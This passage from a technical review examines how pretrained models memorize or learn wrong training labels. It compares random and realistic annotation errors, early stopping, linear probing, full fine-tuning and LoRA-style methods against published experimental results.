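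Their main method, layer swapping, replaced some layers of the model that had memorized the errors with the same layers from its twin. They then ran the mislabelled examples through the combined model. If it no longer predicted the wrong labels, the swapped layers probably mattered for storing them. They checked that performance on the correctly labelled examples stayed the same, and the error there averaged only 0.3%. A variant, layer retraining, reset the chosen layers to their pretrained weights and trained them again on clean examples only.

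Another method was probing, which trains a small classifier on the hidden states of one layer to tell mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. If the classifier does much better at one layer than at the layer below, the higher layer has added information about which examples are mislabelled. A fourth method measured how much each layer's weights would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.

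Dankers and Titov first tested these methods on models in which only two known layers could learn the noisy task. Swapping and retraining found the right layers almost every time, while probing and the gradient method ranked one of the right layers first in just over 60% of cases. The test favours swapping and retraining because it confined the memorization to whole layers, the unit those methods work with. Even so, probing results deserve less weight than swapping results.

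Swapping a single layer undid less than 15% of the memorization for most combinations of model and task. In the two cases that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, they had to replace 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to undo it fully. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, the reverse of what was found in image networks. In every task, replacing the bottom six layers stopped the model from moving mislabelled examples to the wrong class, while replacing the top six did so in only a few.

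To see why, in every layer they drew a line between the average hidden states of two classes and tracked where the mislabelled examples fell along it. The examples moved gradually from their true class toward the class of the wrong label, starting in the first layers. By the upper layers, many had already crossed over to the wrong class, so a swap there came too late.

The crossing came in early layers on tasks that require some understanding of the sentence, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and in late layers on topic classification. The better a model did on new examples of a task, the deeper it tended to memorize the errors, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.75 across all models. So the older view holds in part, for tasks that the model has learned well.

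Which layers matter most depends on model size. In a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, the middle layers mattered most, although the order of the tasks was similar. Dankers and Titov analyzed the mislabelled examples only as a group, so a single wrong label might be stored in fewer layers than the average suggests. The failure of single-layer swaps makes that unlikely for most of the labels.

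### Whether the right answer survives

A model that outputs a memorized wrong label may have lost the ability to find the right one, or it may still compute the right answer and then override it. Du and colleagues tested which of these happens in their addition models that had memorized wrong sums. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it ended there.

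On the mislabelled sums, the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong one about 10%. In the last layer, the correct digit was gone and the memorized one appeared in nearly every case. The same pattern appeared in a larger model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture and random starting weights. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum, although it had only seen a wrong answer to that question.

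They then compared the circuits for right and memorized answers. A circuit is a small set of components and connections in the network that is enough to reproduce a certain behaviour. They found the circuits by estimating how much the output would change if each connection carried the signal from a different input. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for memorized answers often contained the one for right answers.

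Overlap alone doesn't prove that one depends on the other, so Du and colleagues intervened on the models' hidden states. To answer the question about the crush of Adam's mentor, a model first has to work out who the mentor is. It could memorize a wrong answer without this step, by linking the question directly to the answer. The researchers trained linear classifiers to read the mentor's identity from the hidden states, then erased the directions those classifiers used. This substantially lowered the probability of the memorized answers, though less than it lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions. The models evidently used the reasoning for the right answers to produce the memorized wrong ones.

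Du and colleagues tracked how a single neuron changed when an addition model memorized a wrong label. The training set gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorization, the neuron that mattered most for this error was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it responded much as before, but its activation for this particular sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They call such exceptions outlier heuristics. When they restored the neuron activations from before memorization, one layer at a time, the model lost much of its memorization of the wrong answers but kept its accuracy on new sums. This explains how a model can memorize thousands of small exceptions and still add correctly.

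Liu and Lu found something similar under far heavier noise. Networks that solve modular addition use weights that rise and fall like waves. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron and deleted the rest. With 80% of the training labels wrong, the full network did badly on new sums, but the filtered one was almost perfect. In a transformer trained on the same task with noisy labels, a similar filter cut agreement with the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

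The filter depends on knowing in advance that the solution is made of waves, and nobody knows the equivalent for sentiment or medical diagnosis. Choosing which neurons to keep by a general measure of importance gave a much smaller improvement. All of this evidence that correct answers survive in the network comes from networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Dankers and Titov's pretrained models give weaker support, because the middle layers still represented a mislabelled example's true class more clearly than the wrong one in only some tasks, such as topic classification.

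### What this means for early stopping

When a pretrained language model is fine-tuned on data with random label errors, the exact stopping point matters less than it does for a network trained from scratch. Tänzer and colleagues conclude that a fixed number of epochs can be enough. That number doesn't transfer to other settings, because the plateau gets shorter as noise increases, and the third and fourth epochs they report apply to one dataset and one learning rate. Monitoring a validation score is safer, and with symmetric noise the validation labels can be noisy too. Errors made by human annotators are harder to plan for because they often follow patterns that a model can learn along with the task.

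Stopping training too late is hard to repair because the wrong labels are spread over most of the layers. Resetting the last few layers does not reliably make up for it, and going back to a checkpoint saved during the plateau is better than trying to fix the model afterward. The harm from stopping late depends on the noise rate and the task. With 5% wrong sums, Du and colleagues' models memorized the errors with almost no loss of accuracy on new sums, while BERT got worse at entity recognition once memorization began.

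A stopping rule based on validation performance ends training too late to prevent models from memorizing private or copyrighted text. Slack and Al Moubayed instead stopped training when the model's outputs shared too many short phrases with the training text. Across their main models, this reduced word-for-word copying from about 18% of examples to about 8%, but left task performance 7.8% below the best the models had reached.

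Early stopping also can't help with classes that are rare but correctly labelled. BERT learns little from isolated correct examples for the same reason it doesn't learn isolated errors. On CoNLL03, Tänzer and colleagues had to include at least 25 sentences with a rare entity type before BERT began to recognize it in new text, and performance levelled off at about 100. On a biomedical dataset the minimum was almost 50. Longer training doesn't solve the problem, because BERT fitted the few examples it had and still failed on new ones.

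## Random errors and realistic errors

Tänzer and colleagues found a long, safe plateau when they fine-tuned BERT on randomly corrupted labels. Real annotators and labelling programs usually make errors for a reason, often one that is visible in the input. Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore harm a model to very different degrees.

### How a model learns a predictable error

Suppose an annotator is given 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and labels the short ones correctly but marks every long one as negative. If 200 of the positive reviews are long, the noise rate is 20%. A careless annotator who flips 200 labels at random produces the same noise rate, but those errors don't depend on the length of the review.

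The random flips share no pattern, so the model can fit them only one at a time, over many passes through the data. When the errors fall on long reviews, a single rule, "negative if it sounds negative or is long", matches all 1,000 labels, and the 200 wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. The model can learn this rule in the early phase, along with sentiment.

Good features protect a classifier from randomly flipped labels, but they make it easier to learn an annotator's habit of mislabeling texts based on their length. A pretrained language model's features probably already encode length, so even a linear probe could learn this habit.

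The usual safeguards also fail. A model that has learned the rule agrees with all of the annotator's held-out labels, while a model that judges sentiment perfectly agrees with only 80%, so selecting models on a noisy validation set picks the wrong one. Every long positive review is mislabelled, but the transition matrix shows only that most reviews of each class keep their label (60% of positive reviews and all negative ones).

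Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, found errors of this sort in the human labels of CIFAR-10N. They trained 1,500 networks on a set with about 17% wrong labels, leaving a random 30% of the examples under study out of each network's training. They then estimated how often a network predicts an example's label when it has trained on that example and when it has not. For a memorized label, the first probability is high and the second is low. For many of the wrong human labels, both were above 0.6, so the networks had learned the error from other images. This was rare for synthetic errors with the same transition matrix, which the networks often failed to learn at all.

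Lim and colleagues then looked at the images in the feature space of CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. Images whose wrong labels the networks had learned without memorizing formed tight clusters. One cluster of deer images was mostly labeled "horse", the nearest other class.

Such errors reduce accuracy. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* compared training on the human labels of CIFAR-10N with training on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. Ordinary training was 4 to 6 points less accurate with the human labels at noise rates of 9% to 18%, and 9 points less accurate at 40%. The gap was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and Liu and colleagues' regularization method did slightly better with the human labels of CIFAR-10 than with the synthetic ones. The size of the gap therefore depends on the dataset and the training method.

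### Six sources of real errors in entity recognition

Those networks started from random weights. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, fine-tuned a pretrained language model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, on real errors. They took 5,885 sentences from CoNLL03, the news dataset that Tänzer and colleagues used, and collected six sets of noisy labels for the same sentences:

- **Expert:** the dataset's original annotations, which later researchers corrected.
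- **Crowd:** a majority vote among crowd workers.
- **Crowd++:** the same workers' labels, but with the correct label wherever at least one worker had given it.
- **Distant:** automatic matches between the text and Wikidata or lists of names.
- **Weak:** a majority vote among 16 sources, such as hand-written rules and models trained on other text.
- **LLM:** labels from GPT-3.5, which saw one example of the output format.

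For each set, they also simulated symmetric errors and class-conditional errors that followed the transition matrix of the real errors. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, they measured F1 on clean test data. A model trained on clean labels reached 94.0.

| Labels | Noise rate | F1, real errors | F1, class-conditional errors | F1, symmetric errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
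| Crowd++ | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Distant | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Weak | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| LLM | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

The noise rate here is 100 minus the F1 of the noisy labels against the clean ones. The simulated errors match the real ones only loosely, because Merdjanovska and colleagues matched them by token, not by entity. For example, the class-conditional version of the distant labels had a noise rate of 39.2% and still produced a better model than the real distant labels did.

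On average, symmetric errors lowered scores by about 3 points, class-conditional errors by 17 and real errors by 20. Most of the harm therefore came from how the errors were spread over the classes, which a transition matrix captures. For example, the model trained on the distant labels found 85% of the people in the test text but only 14% of the "miscellaneous" entities, compared with 86% after clean training. The knowledge bases probably covered few such entities, so the model learned to skip them. The dependence of real errors on individual inputs lowered scores by a few more points, except with the weak labels, where the real errors did less harm than the simulated ones.

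The models made the same kinds of errors on new text as their annotators had made in the training labels. Missing entities made up 65% of the errors in the distant labels and 65% of the test errors of a model trained on those labels, compared with 14% after clean training. Entities with the wrong type made up 74% of the errors in the expert labels and 54% of the test errors of a model trained on those labels, compared with 30% after clean training.

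Merdjanovska and colleagues also extended training to 100 epochs and scored each model after every epoch against both the noisy and the clean labels of its training set. With class-conditional errors, the models at first agreed more with the clean labels, as in Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, and fitted the errors much later. With real errors, they agreed more with the noisy labels throughout training. This happened with all six label sets, with two sets of German labels and with a smaller model. It also happened when a model trained on the Crowd++ labels started from random weights, so pretraining is not the cause.

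They call this immediate memorization, though in many cases "learning" is probably the better word, since the models made the same kinds of error on unseen sentences. Either way, the models have no early phase of fitting only the correct labels, in which training could be stopped. Even when the researchers used the clean test set to choose the best epoch, the average F1 over the six noisy sets rose by only 0.7 points, from 74.4 to 75.1. Training only on the sentences without any label errors raised it to 84.7, although that left just 1,705 of the 4,879 training sentences in the LLM set. Of the six noise-robust methods they tried, only one clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on average, by 1.3 points. It selects examples by confidence and has a teacher model relabel the data.

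### Rules and disagreements in text classification

Zhu and colleagues reported in 2022 that BERT is robust to random label errors in text classification. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, tested BERT on realistic errors. Two of their datasets contain Hausa and Yorùbá news texts that were labeled by topic using automatic rules. One rule assigned texts to the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. In Hausa, where the rules got 50% of the training labels wrong, BERT's accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 82.7% after training on clean labels. In Yorùbá, where 33% were wrong, it was 64.7%, compared with 76.2%. The Hausa dataset has five topics, so if the errors had been spread evenly over the wrong topics, texts would still have had the correct label four times as often as any particular wrong one.

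They also tried to clean these datasets. They trained BERT on part of the data, computed its loss on the rest and dropped the examples with the highest losses. The noise rate fell only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá. A model trained on a rule's labels predicts the labels the rule would give new examples, so the rule's errors don't have unusually high losses.

For their other two datasets, Agro and Aldarmaki replaced some correct labels with labels on which human annotators had disagreed, a scheme that Chong and colleagues developed.

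| Noise rate | TweetNLP (parts of speech) | SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 82.0% |

At 30% noise, performance fell by 18 points on TweetNLP and 3 on SNLI. Agro and Aldarmaki suspect that many SNLI labels were debatable to begin with. In one example, a man plays a seven-string bass on stage, and the question is whether "The man is playing an old guitar" contradicts this or is unrelated to it. Dataset size may also matter, since SNLI has 363,000 training examples and TweetNLP has fewer than 12,000. The study didn't test random flips on the same data, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the structure of the errors.

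### Random flips and confusable answers

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) varied the structure of the label errors while holding the error rate fixed. The study fine-tuned Laya, a text model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote all the training messages, their labels and the 1,065 test items. With clean labels, accuracy rose from 69.4% before fine-tuning to 74.3% with 143 training rows, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818.

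They then replaced some of the training labels. For symmetric noise, they picked a wrong option at random. For confusable-pair noise, they always picked the wrong option that the models trained on clean labels gave the highest probability. Many messages about logging in, for instance, would get the label for password problems.

| Training rows | Wrong labels | Accuracy | Loss compared with clean labels |
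|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | 10%, symmetric | 86.7% | 0.2 points |
| 2,818 | 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | 3.4 points |
| 2,818 | 40%, symmetric | 78.1% | 8.7 points |
| 2,818 | 20%, confusable pair | 79.4% | 7.4 points |
| 1,413 | 20%, symmetric | 79.7% | 5.6 points |

Confusable errors at 20% reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random (symmetric) errors at the same rate, and nearly as much as random errors at 40%. Khan and Misri estimated that the full set would give the same accuracy as about 1,100 clean rows with 20% random errors, but only about 455 with 20% confusable errors. Random errors also reduced accuracy more when there were fewer rows.

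Each row of the table is a single training run. At 10% symmetric noise, the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so a small loss is possible. Confusable-pair noise differs from symmetric noise in two ways, since the wrong labels for each class all go to one option and that option is easy to confuse with the right one. A run that sent each class's errors to a fixed but unrelated option would separate the two effects, but Khan and Misri did not do one. They also chose the pairs using the test items, which may have slightly exaggerated the damage.

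### What a synthetic noise rate can predict

An experiment with symmetric flips shows how well a model and training method cope with errors that have no pattern. It often gives a lower bound on the damage from real errors, but the bound can be very loose. In the entity-recognition benchmark, about 46% of the LLM's labels were wrong. Simulating that error rate with symmetric flips would have predicted a loss of about 4 points of F1, but the real loss was 31. Using the true transition matrix would have predicted a loss of 25, though estimating that matrix requires some correct labels.

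Real errors can also reduce accuracy less than random ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced up to 80% of the images in two datasets with wrongly labelled images from Google image search, and separately flipped labels at random at the same rates. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet and averaged its peak accuracy over ten noise levels. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, the average was 82.4% with the web errors and 70.0% with random flips. On Mini-ImageNet the averages were almost equal, at 81.6% with the web errors and 82.3% with random flips.

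One likely reason is that many of the web images belonged to none of the dataset's classes. Training on such an image labeled as a car model may distort what the network learns about that model, but it doesn't teach the network to mistake one model for another. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that the web images resembled the correct ones enough to be useful. Accuracy also fell much less after its peak with web errors than with random flips, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all, so early stopping didn't help much there either.

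The harm from a predictable error thus depends on whether its pattern applies to the inputs the model will receive later. The noise rate doesn't measure this, even when a weaker model writes the labels, since two models with equal error rates can make errors with different patterns. Rankings of remedies also don't transfer reliably between types of error. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created errors by having a pool of classifiers label blurred or otherwise degraded inputs. Two popular noise-robust methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these labels in ways they did not when imperfect classifiers produced a similar number of errors.

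### Finding out which kind of noise is present

The most direct check is to carefully relabel a random sample. With 400 examples and a true noise rate of 20%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The sample also shows which classes are mislabeled and which wrong labels they receive. If most of the errors in a class have the same wrong label, simulating the noise with symmetric flips will probably underestimate the damage.

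*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* gives a method for testing whether errors also depend on the input. It takes all examples with the same true label, divides them into five clusters by their features and compares how often each wrong label occurs in each cluster. If the errors are class-conditional, these rates differ between clusters only by chance. On CIFAR-10N, the rates differed far more than chance would explain. In the film review example, a sample of 400 would contain about 200 positive reviews, or 40 per cluster. Class-conditional errors would give every cluster an error rate of about 40%, give or take 8 points. The annotator who dislikes long reviews would produce rates near 100% in clusters of long reviews and near zero in the others.

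A practitioner can also use the relabelled sample to test whether the model learns the annotators' errors. They train on four fifths of the noisy data, predict the labels of the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. If the errors are random, the model will mostly predict the true label for the examples found to be mislabelled. If it often predicts the annotator's wrong label, it has learned the error from other examples, and stopping training earlier probably won't help.

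When nobody can supply correct labels, a second labeller gives a rougher indication of label errors. Khan and Misri had a language model from a different family label their test items, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. On questions with named options, it chose the confusable option in 16 of 33 disagreements (48%), against about 27% expected by chance. That number fell to 11 when they chose the confusable pairs without using the disputed items, so the evidence for a pattern is weak. Two language models may also share errors, which this comparison can't detect.

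Merdjanovska and colleagues fine-tuned on the noisy entity labels, then for five more epochs on 100 correctly labeled sentences. The average F1 over the six noisy sets rose from 74.4 to 80.8, a much larger gain than perfect early stopping gave.

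## Training a linear layer, a low-rank adapter or the whole model

A practitioner who can't correct wrong labels can still limit their effect by choosing how many weights to fine-tune. With fewer trainable weights, a model usually memorizes fewer errors, but it also has less room to adapt to the task. Which effect is larger depends on the noise, the quality of the pretrained features and the amount of data.

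### When a linear probe can ignore the noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out when a learner can train on noisy labels as if they were correct. Their theory covers instance-dependent noise and rests on a quantity they call relative signal strength. For a given input, let pᵢ be the probability that its true label is class i, and qᵢ the probability that its label in the dataset is class i. The relative signal strength is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

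(max q − qⱼ) / (max p − pⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinity. The top of the fraction is the lead of the most common noisy label over class j, and the bottom is the same lead among the true labels. Suppose an image certainly shows a dog, and annotators label such images "cat" 30% of the time, "dog" 60% and "horse" 10%. The lead over "cat" shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and the lead over "horse" from 1 to 0.5, so the strength is 0.3. If the annotators always chose "horse", it would be 0. Under symmetric noise the strength is the same for every input, 1 − ηK/(K − 1), or 0.56 for ten classes at 40% noise.

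Now suppose the strength exceeds some value κ for all inputs except a share ε. The learner picks, from a family of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the n noisy training labels. Zhu and colleagues proved that its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at most about

ε + (1/κ) · √(V/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. V is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. They also proved that no method that sees only the noisy data can guarantee much less than ε(K − 1)/K + (1/κ) · √(1/n) across all such problems. Ignoring the noise therefore gives nearly the best guarantee available.

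The second term shrinks as the dataset grows. Noise has the same effect on it as reducing the number of examples from n to κ²n. For two classes and symmetric noise, κ² is (1 − 2η)², the same factor as in the averaging model of pretrained features. The first term does not shrink with more data. It covers the inputs for which a wrong label is more likely than the correct one, such as long positive film reviews that one annotator always marks as negative.

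The guarantee is for the worst case, so a method with some trusted labels, or with knowledge of how the errors arose, can do better. It also gives no useful bound when V is large compared with n, as it is for a big network trained end to end. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend a linear probe on features from a model that never saw the noisy labels. They tested this on the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, using logistic regression tuned by cross-validation on the noisy labels. ProMix and DivideMix, in the first two rows, are specialized noisy-label methods.

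| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Linear probe, DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear probe, ImageNet ResNet-50 features | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| Linear classifier, raw pixels | 40.7% | 40.4% | 38.4% | 16.6% |

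The DINOv2 probe beat the best published results except on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels. Its accuracy came mostly from the DINOv2 features, since the same procedure with ImageNet features finished well below both specialized methods. The classifier on raw pixels lost only 2 points between 9% and 40% noise, but it was too inaccurate to be of much use. Replacing the cross-entropy loss on the DINOv2 features with any of four noise-robust losses changed accuracy on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels by at most one point and slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100N.

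Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label is the most common one for at most 4% of images in the noisiest CIFAR-10N set, although 40% of its labels are wrong. They got this figure by comparing probes trained on clean and noisy labels, so it nearly restates the probe's loss of accuracy (from 99.3% to 95.7%) and gives little independent support to the theory. A test with synthetic instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10 is more informative. The probe reached 93.4% at 40% noise but only 74.7% at 50%. With 50% symmetric noise in a ten-class problem, the true label would still be by far the most common, so the drop probably comes from images whose most common label is now wrong.

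### Fine-tuning after probing

Zhu and colleagues also took trained probes and continued by fine-tuning the whole network on the same labels.

| Features | Training | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Probe | 90.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 71.8% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Probe, then fine-tune | 95.9% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 82.3% | 63.9% |
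| SimCLR ResNet-50 | Probe | 92.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | Probe, then fine-tune | 94.1% | 89.1% | 84.5% | 65.0% | 74.4% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 (small) | Probe | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| DINOv2 (small) | Probe, then fine-tune | 98.2% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 67.4% | 90.0% | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning beat a linear probe by 2 to 6 points on clean CIFAR-10 labels but trailed it by 13 to 24 points on the noisiest labels, with the largest losses for the best features. With ImageNet weights, the two methods tied when about 17% of the labels were wrong. With SimCLR and DINOv2, the probe was already ahead at 9%. On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet weights, however, fine-tuning was still a point ahead at 40% noise. The frozen features suit that task badly, and adapting them gains over 10 points on clean labels, which is enough to offset the harm from memorized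 errors. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier would probably have reduced the losses in the other cases.

In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023) examined how full fine-tuning changes a model's features. They fine-tuned four pretrained image models on CIFAR-100 for five epochs, with 10% or 90% symmetric noise, and plotted the features of test images from ten classes. At 10% noise, the classes formed tighter clusters than before fine-tuning. At 90% noise, the clusters mixed, most of all in a model whose clusters were already poorly defined. With 100 classes, the correct label is still the most common one at 90% noise, so a learner could still find the truth. The plots show the direction of the change but not its size.

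Their method, TURN, uses the probe to make the data safe enough for fine-tuning:

1. Compute the pretrained features of every image once, and train a linear classifier on them with generalized cross-entropy. This loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the predicted probability of the given label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals mean absolute error (up to a constant factor) at q = 1, so larger values of q weaken the pull of labels that the model finds implausible.
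2. Compute the loss of every training example. Within each class, fit two bell curves to the losses and keep the examples that very probably belong to the lower one.
3. Draw the same number of kept examples from every class, and fine-tune the whole model on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Repeat steps 2 and 3 every epoch.

TURN discards the suspicious examples, because a pretrained model can learn a task from few examples. This saves training time. Ahn and colleagues found that training a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 took 574 minutes with DivideMix and 109 minutes with ordinary training, and most of the additional time goes on making use of the doubtful examples. They report that TURN is faster and more accurate than earlier methods on several benchmarks, including Clothing1M. The equal-numbers rule can discard many usable examples, though, because if only 50 examples of one class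 survive the filter, every other class also gets 50. Like Agro and Aldarmaki's attempt at cleaning, the filter fails when the model has learned the annotators' errors.

### Adapters, LoRA and other small modules

In LoRA, the weight matrix of a layer becomes

W = W₀ + BA,

where W₀ is the frozen pretrained matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The update BA can have at most rank r. Other methods also train very few weights. Adapters are small new layers between the existing ones, BitFit trains only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), and prompt tuning adds trainable vectors to the input.

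Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) compared all four with full fine-tuning in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, the paper that introduced CleaR. They trained BERT-base for 20 epochs on SST-5 (film-review sentences labelled with one of five grades of sentiment) and BANKING77 (customers' questions to a bank labelled with one of 77 intents). Each cell gives peak accuracy, then average accuracy over the last few epochs, under symmetric noise.

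| Method | Share of weights trained | SST-5, 20% noise | SST-5, 40% noise | SST-5, 60% noise | BANKING77, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 51.3 / 47.0 | 50.6 / 42.9 | 47.9 / 35.5 | 78.2 / 58.5 |
| Adapter | 0.455% | 51.9 / 48.1 | 50.5 / 45.8 | 47.2 / 38.1 | 80.9 / 67.1 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.111% | 52.0 / 49.5 | 50.2 / 47.5 | 48.2 / 46.1 | 81.9 / 77.5 |
| BitFit | 0.078% | 51.7 / 51.0 | 50.8 / 48.1 | 48.1 / 43.5 | 80.1 / 76.5 |
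| Prompt tuning | 0.024% | 51.1 / 48.6 | 50.7 / 49.1 | 47.7 / 45.7 | 83.2 / 77.2 |

On SST-5, full fine-tuning and the small modules reached almost the same peak scores at every noise rate, but the small modules lost much less afterwards. At 60% noise, full fine-tuning fell 12 points from its peak and LoRA fell 2. On this dataset, LoRA would therefore help mainly when there is no reliable rule for when to stop training. On BANKING77 the peaks differed too, by up to 5 points at 60% noise.

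LoRA's advantage was much smaller when the errors were less random. With 60% instance-dependent noise on SST-5, full fine-tuning ended at 38.9% and LoRA at 39.8%, compared with a gap of more than 10 points under symmetric noise at the same rate. At 40% pair-flip noise on BANKING77, LoRA ended 7 points ahead of full fine-tuning, but its peak was 2 points lower.

Kim and colleagues also found that the small modules had trouble learning the correct labels. On SST-5 at 60% noise, the modules' training loss on correctly labelled examples stayed far higher than when they were trained on the correct examples alone. They conclude that limited capacity lets wrong labels interfere with learning the right ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, however. Even a model that identified the true class of every sentence and accounted exactly for the noise rate would give the true class a probability of 0.4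 and each of the other four 0.15, so its loss on the correct labels would be −ln 0.4 = 0.92.

CleaR tries to recover the lost learning by choosing which small modules each example trains. After a few ordinary epochs, it fits two bell curves to the training losses and computes the probability p that each label is correct. In each layer, the example passes through the trainable module with probability γp, where γ is a cap between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise through the frozen pretrained layer alone. With γ = 1 and p = 0.7, an example trains about 7 out of 10 modules. A second loss term keeps predictions close to the average of the model's earlier predictions.

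At 60% symmetric noise on SST-5, CleaR raised LoRA's peak accuracy from 48.2% to 50.0% and its final accuracy from 46.1% to 48.9%. With adapters, final accuracy rose from 38.1% to 49.7%. To check that the routing itself mattered, Kim and colleagues removed the second loss term and varied the routing. Final accuracy was 48.6% when they routed by p, 40.5% when they routed at random, and 34.3% when they favoured suspicious examples. Excluding suspicious examples from the modules' training altogether gave 44.2%, which was worse than the softer approach of routing by p. But p comes from the losses, as in TURN, so it has the same weakness to errors that the model can learn.

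### Does a lack of capacity explain LoRA's resistance?

The unreviewed preprint *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) offers three theorems, on LoRA's capacity, its best rank and the timing of memorization.

The first theorem is based on the number of degrees of freedom in a rank-r update. B and A together contain r(d + k) numbers, but r² are redundant, since multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. The update therefore has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. Steele argues that once the number of training examples exceeds this, there are some assignments of labels that no rank-r update can fit. For one 768 × 768 matrix at rank 8, the limit is 8 × 1,528 = 12,224, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix.

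But models have many matrices. Steele's text experiments use DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, and adapt the query and value matrices in each layer, which control how tokens exchange information. At rank 8, twelve such adapters have about 147,000 degrees of freedom. At the same rank, a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and query and value matrices 4,096 wide has about 4.2 million. A fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples with 30% noise contains only 15,000 wrong labels. This comparison is crude, because a deep network is not a single linear map, but it suggests that the adapters have more than enough capacity to fit every wrong label.

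Kim and colleagues applied a rank-4 LoRA, an adapter with about 147,000 degrees of freedom, to BERT-base's 24 query and value matrices. At 60% noise, about 5,100 of the roughly 8,500 training sentences in SST-5 had wrong labels. LoRA had nearly thirty degrees of freedom for each wrong label but still memorized few of them in 20 epochs. It probably memorizes slowly rather than being unable to memorize. Slow memorization would also be consistent with failures such as that of Qwen2, a larger language model whose accuracy collapsed under LoRA when 40% of the labels were flipped.

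Steele's own test suggests that capacity matters somewhat at very low ranks. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, adapters of rank 2 and 4 stayed below 100% training accuracy after 50 epochs with noisy labels, while ranks 32 and 64 could approach it even at 40% noise. The low ranks may simply have needed more epochs, though. As Steele acknowledges, the theorem shows only that some labelings cannot be fitted, and the labels in a particular noisy dataset may not be among them.

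The second theorem splits the expected error into three terms, up to constants:

r^(−2α) + rd/n + ηrd/n.

The first is the error from a rank too low to express the task, where α says how quickly the task's structure can be compressed. The other two are the errors from having limited data and from fitting noise. Minimizing the sum over r gives a best rank proportional to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)).

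Steele concludes that practitioners should lower the rank when they suspect noise, but this formula implies a reduction so small that it is hardly worth making. Going from no noise to 40% noise divides the best rank by 1.4^(1/(2α + 1)), which is 1.12 for α = 1 and 1.07 for α = 2, the range Steele considers typical. A best rank of 8 would become a little over 7. The formula may understate the effect, since it treats wrong labels only as additional variance and ignores that they also weaken the signal. Steele checked it with a sweep of ranks on AG News at 30% noise, which found a best rank of about 8, but a sweep at one noise rate can't show whether the best rank falls as noise increases.

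The third theorem puts the switch from learning the pattern to memorizing errors at a time proportional to

ln(1/η) / (γσᵣ),

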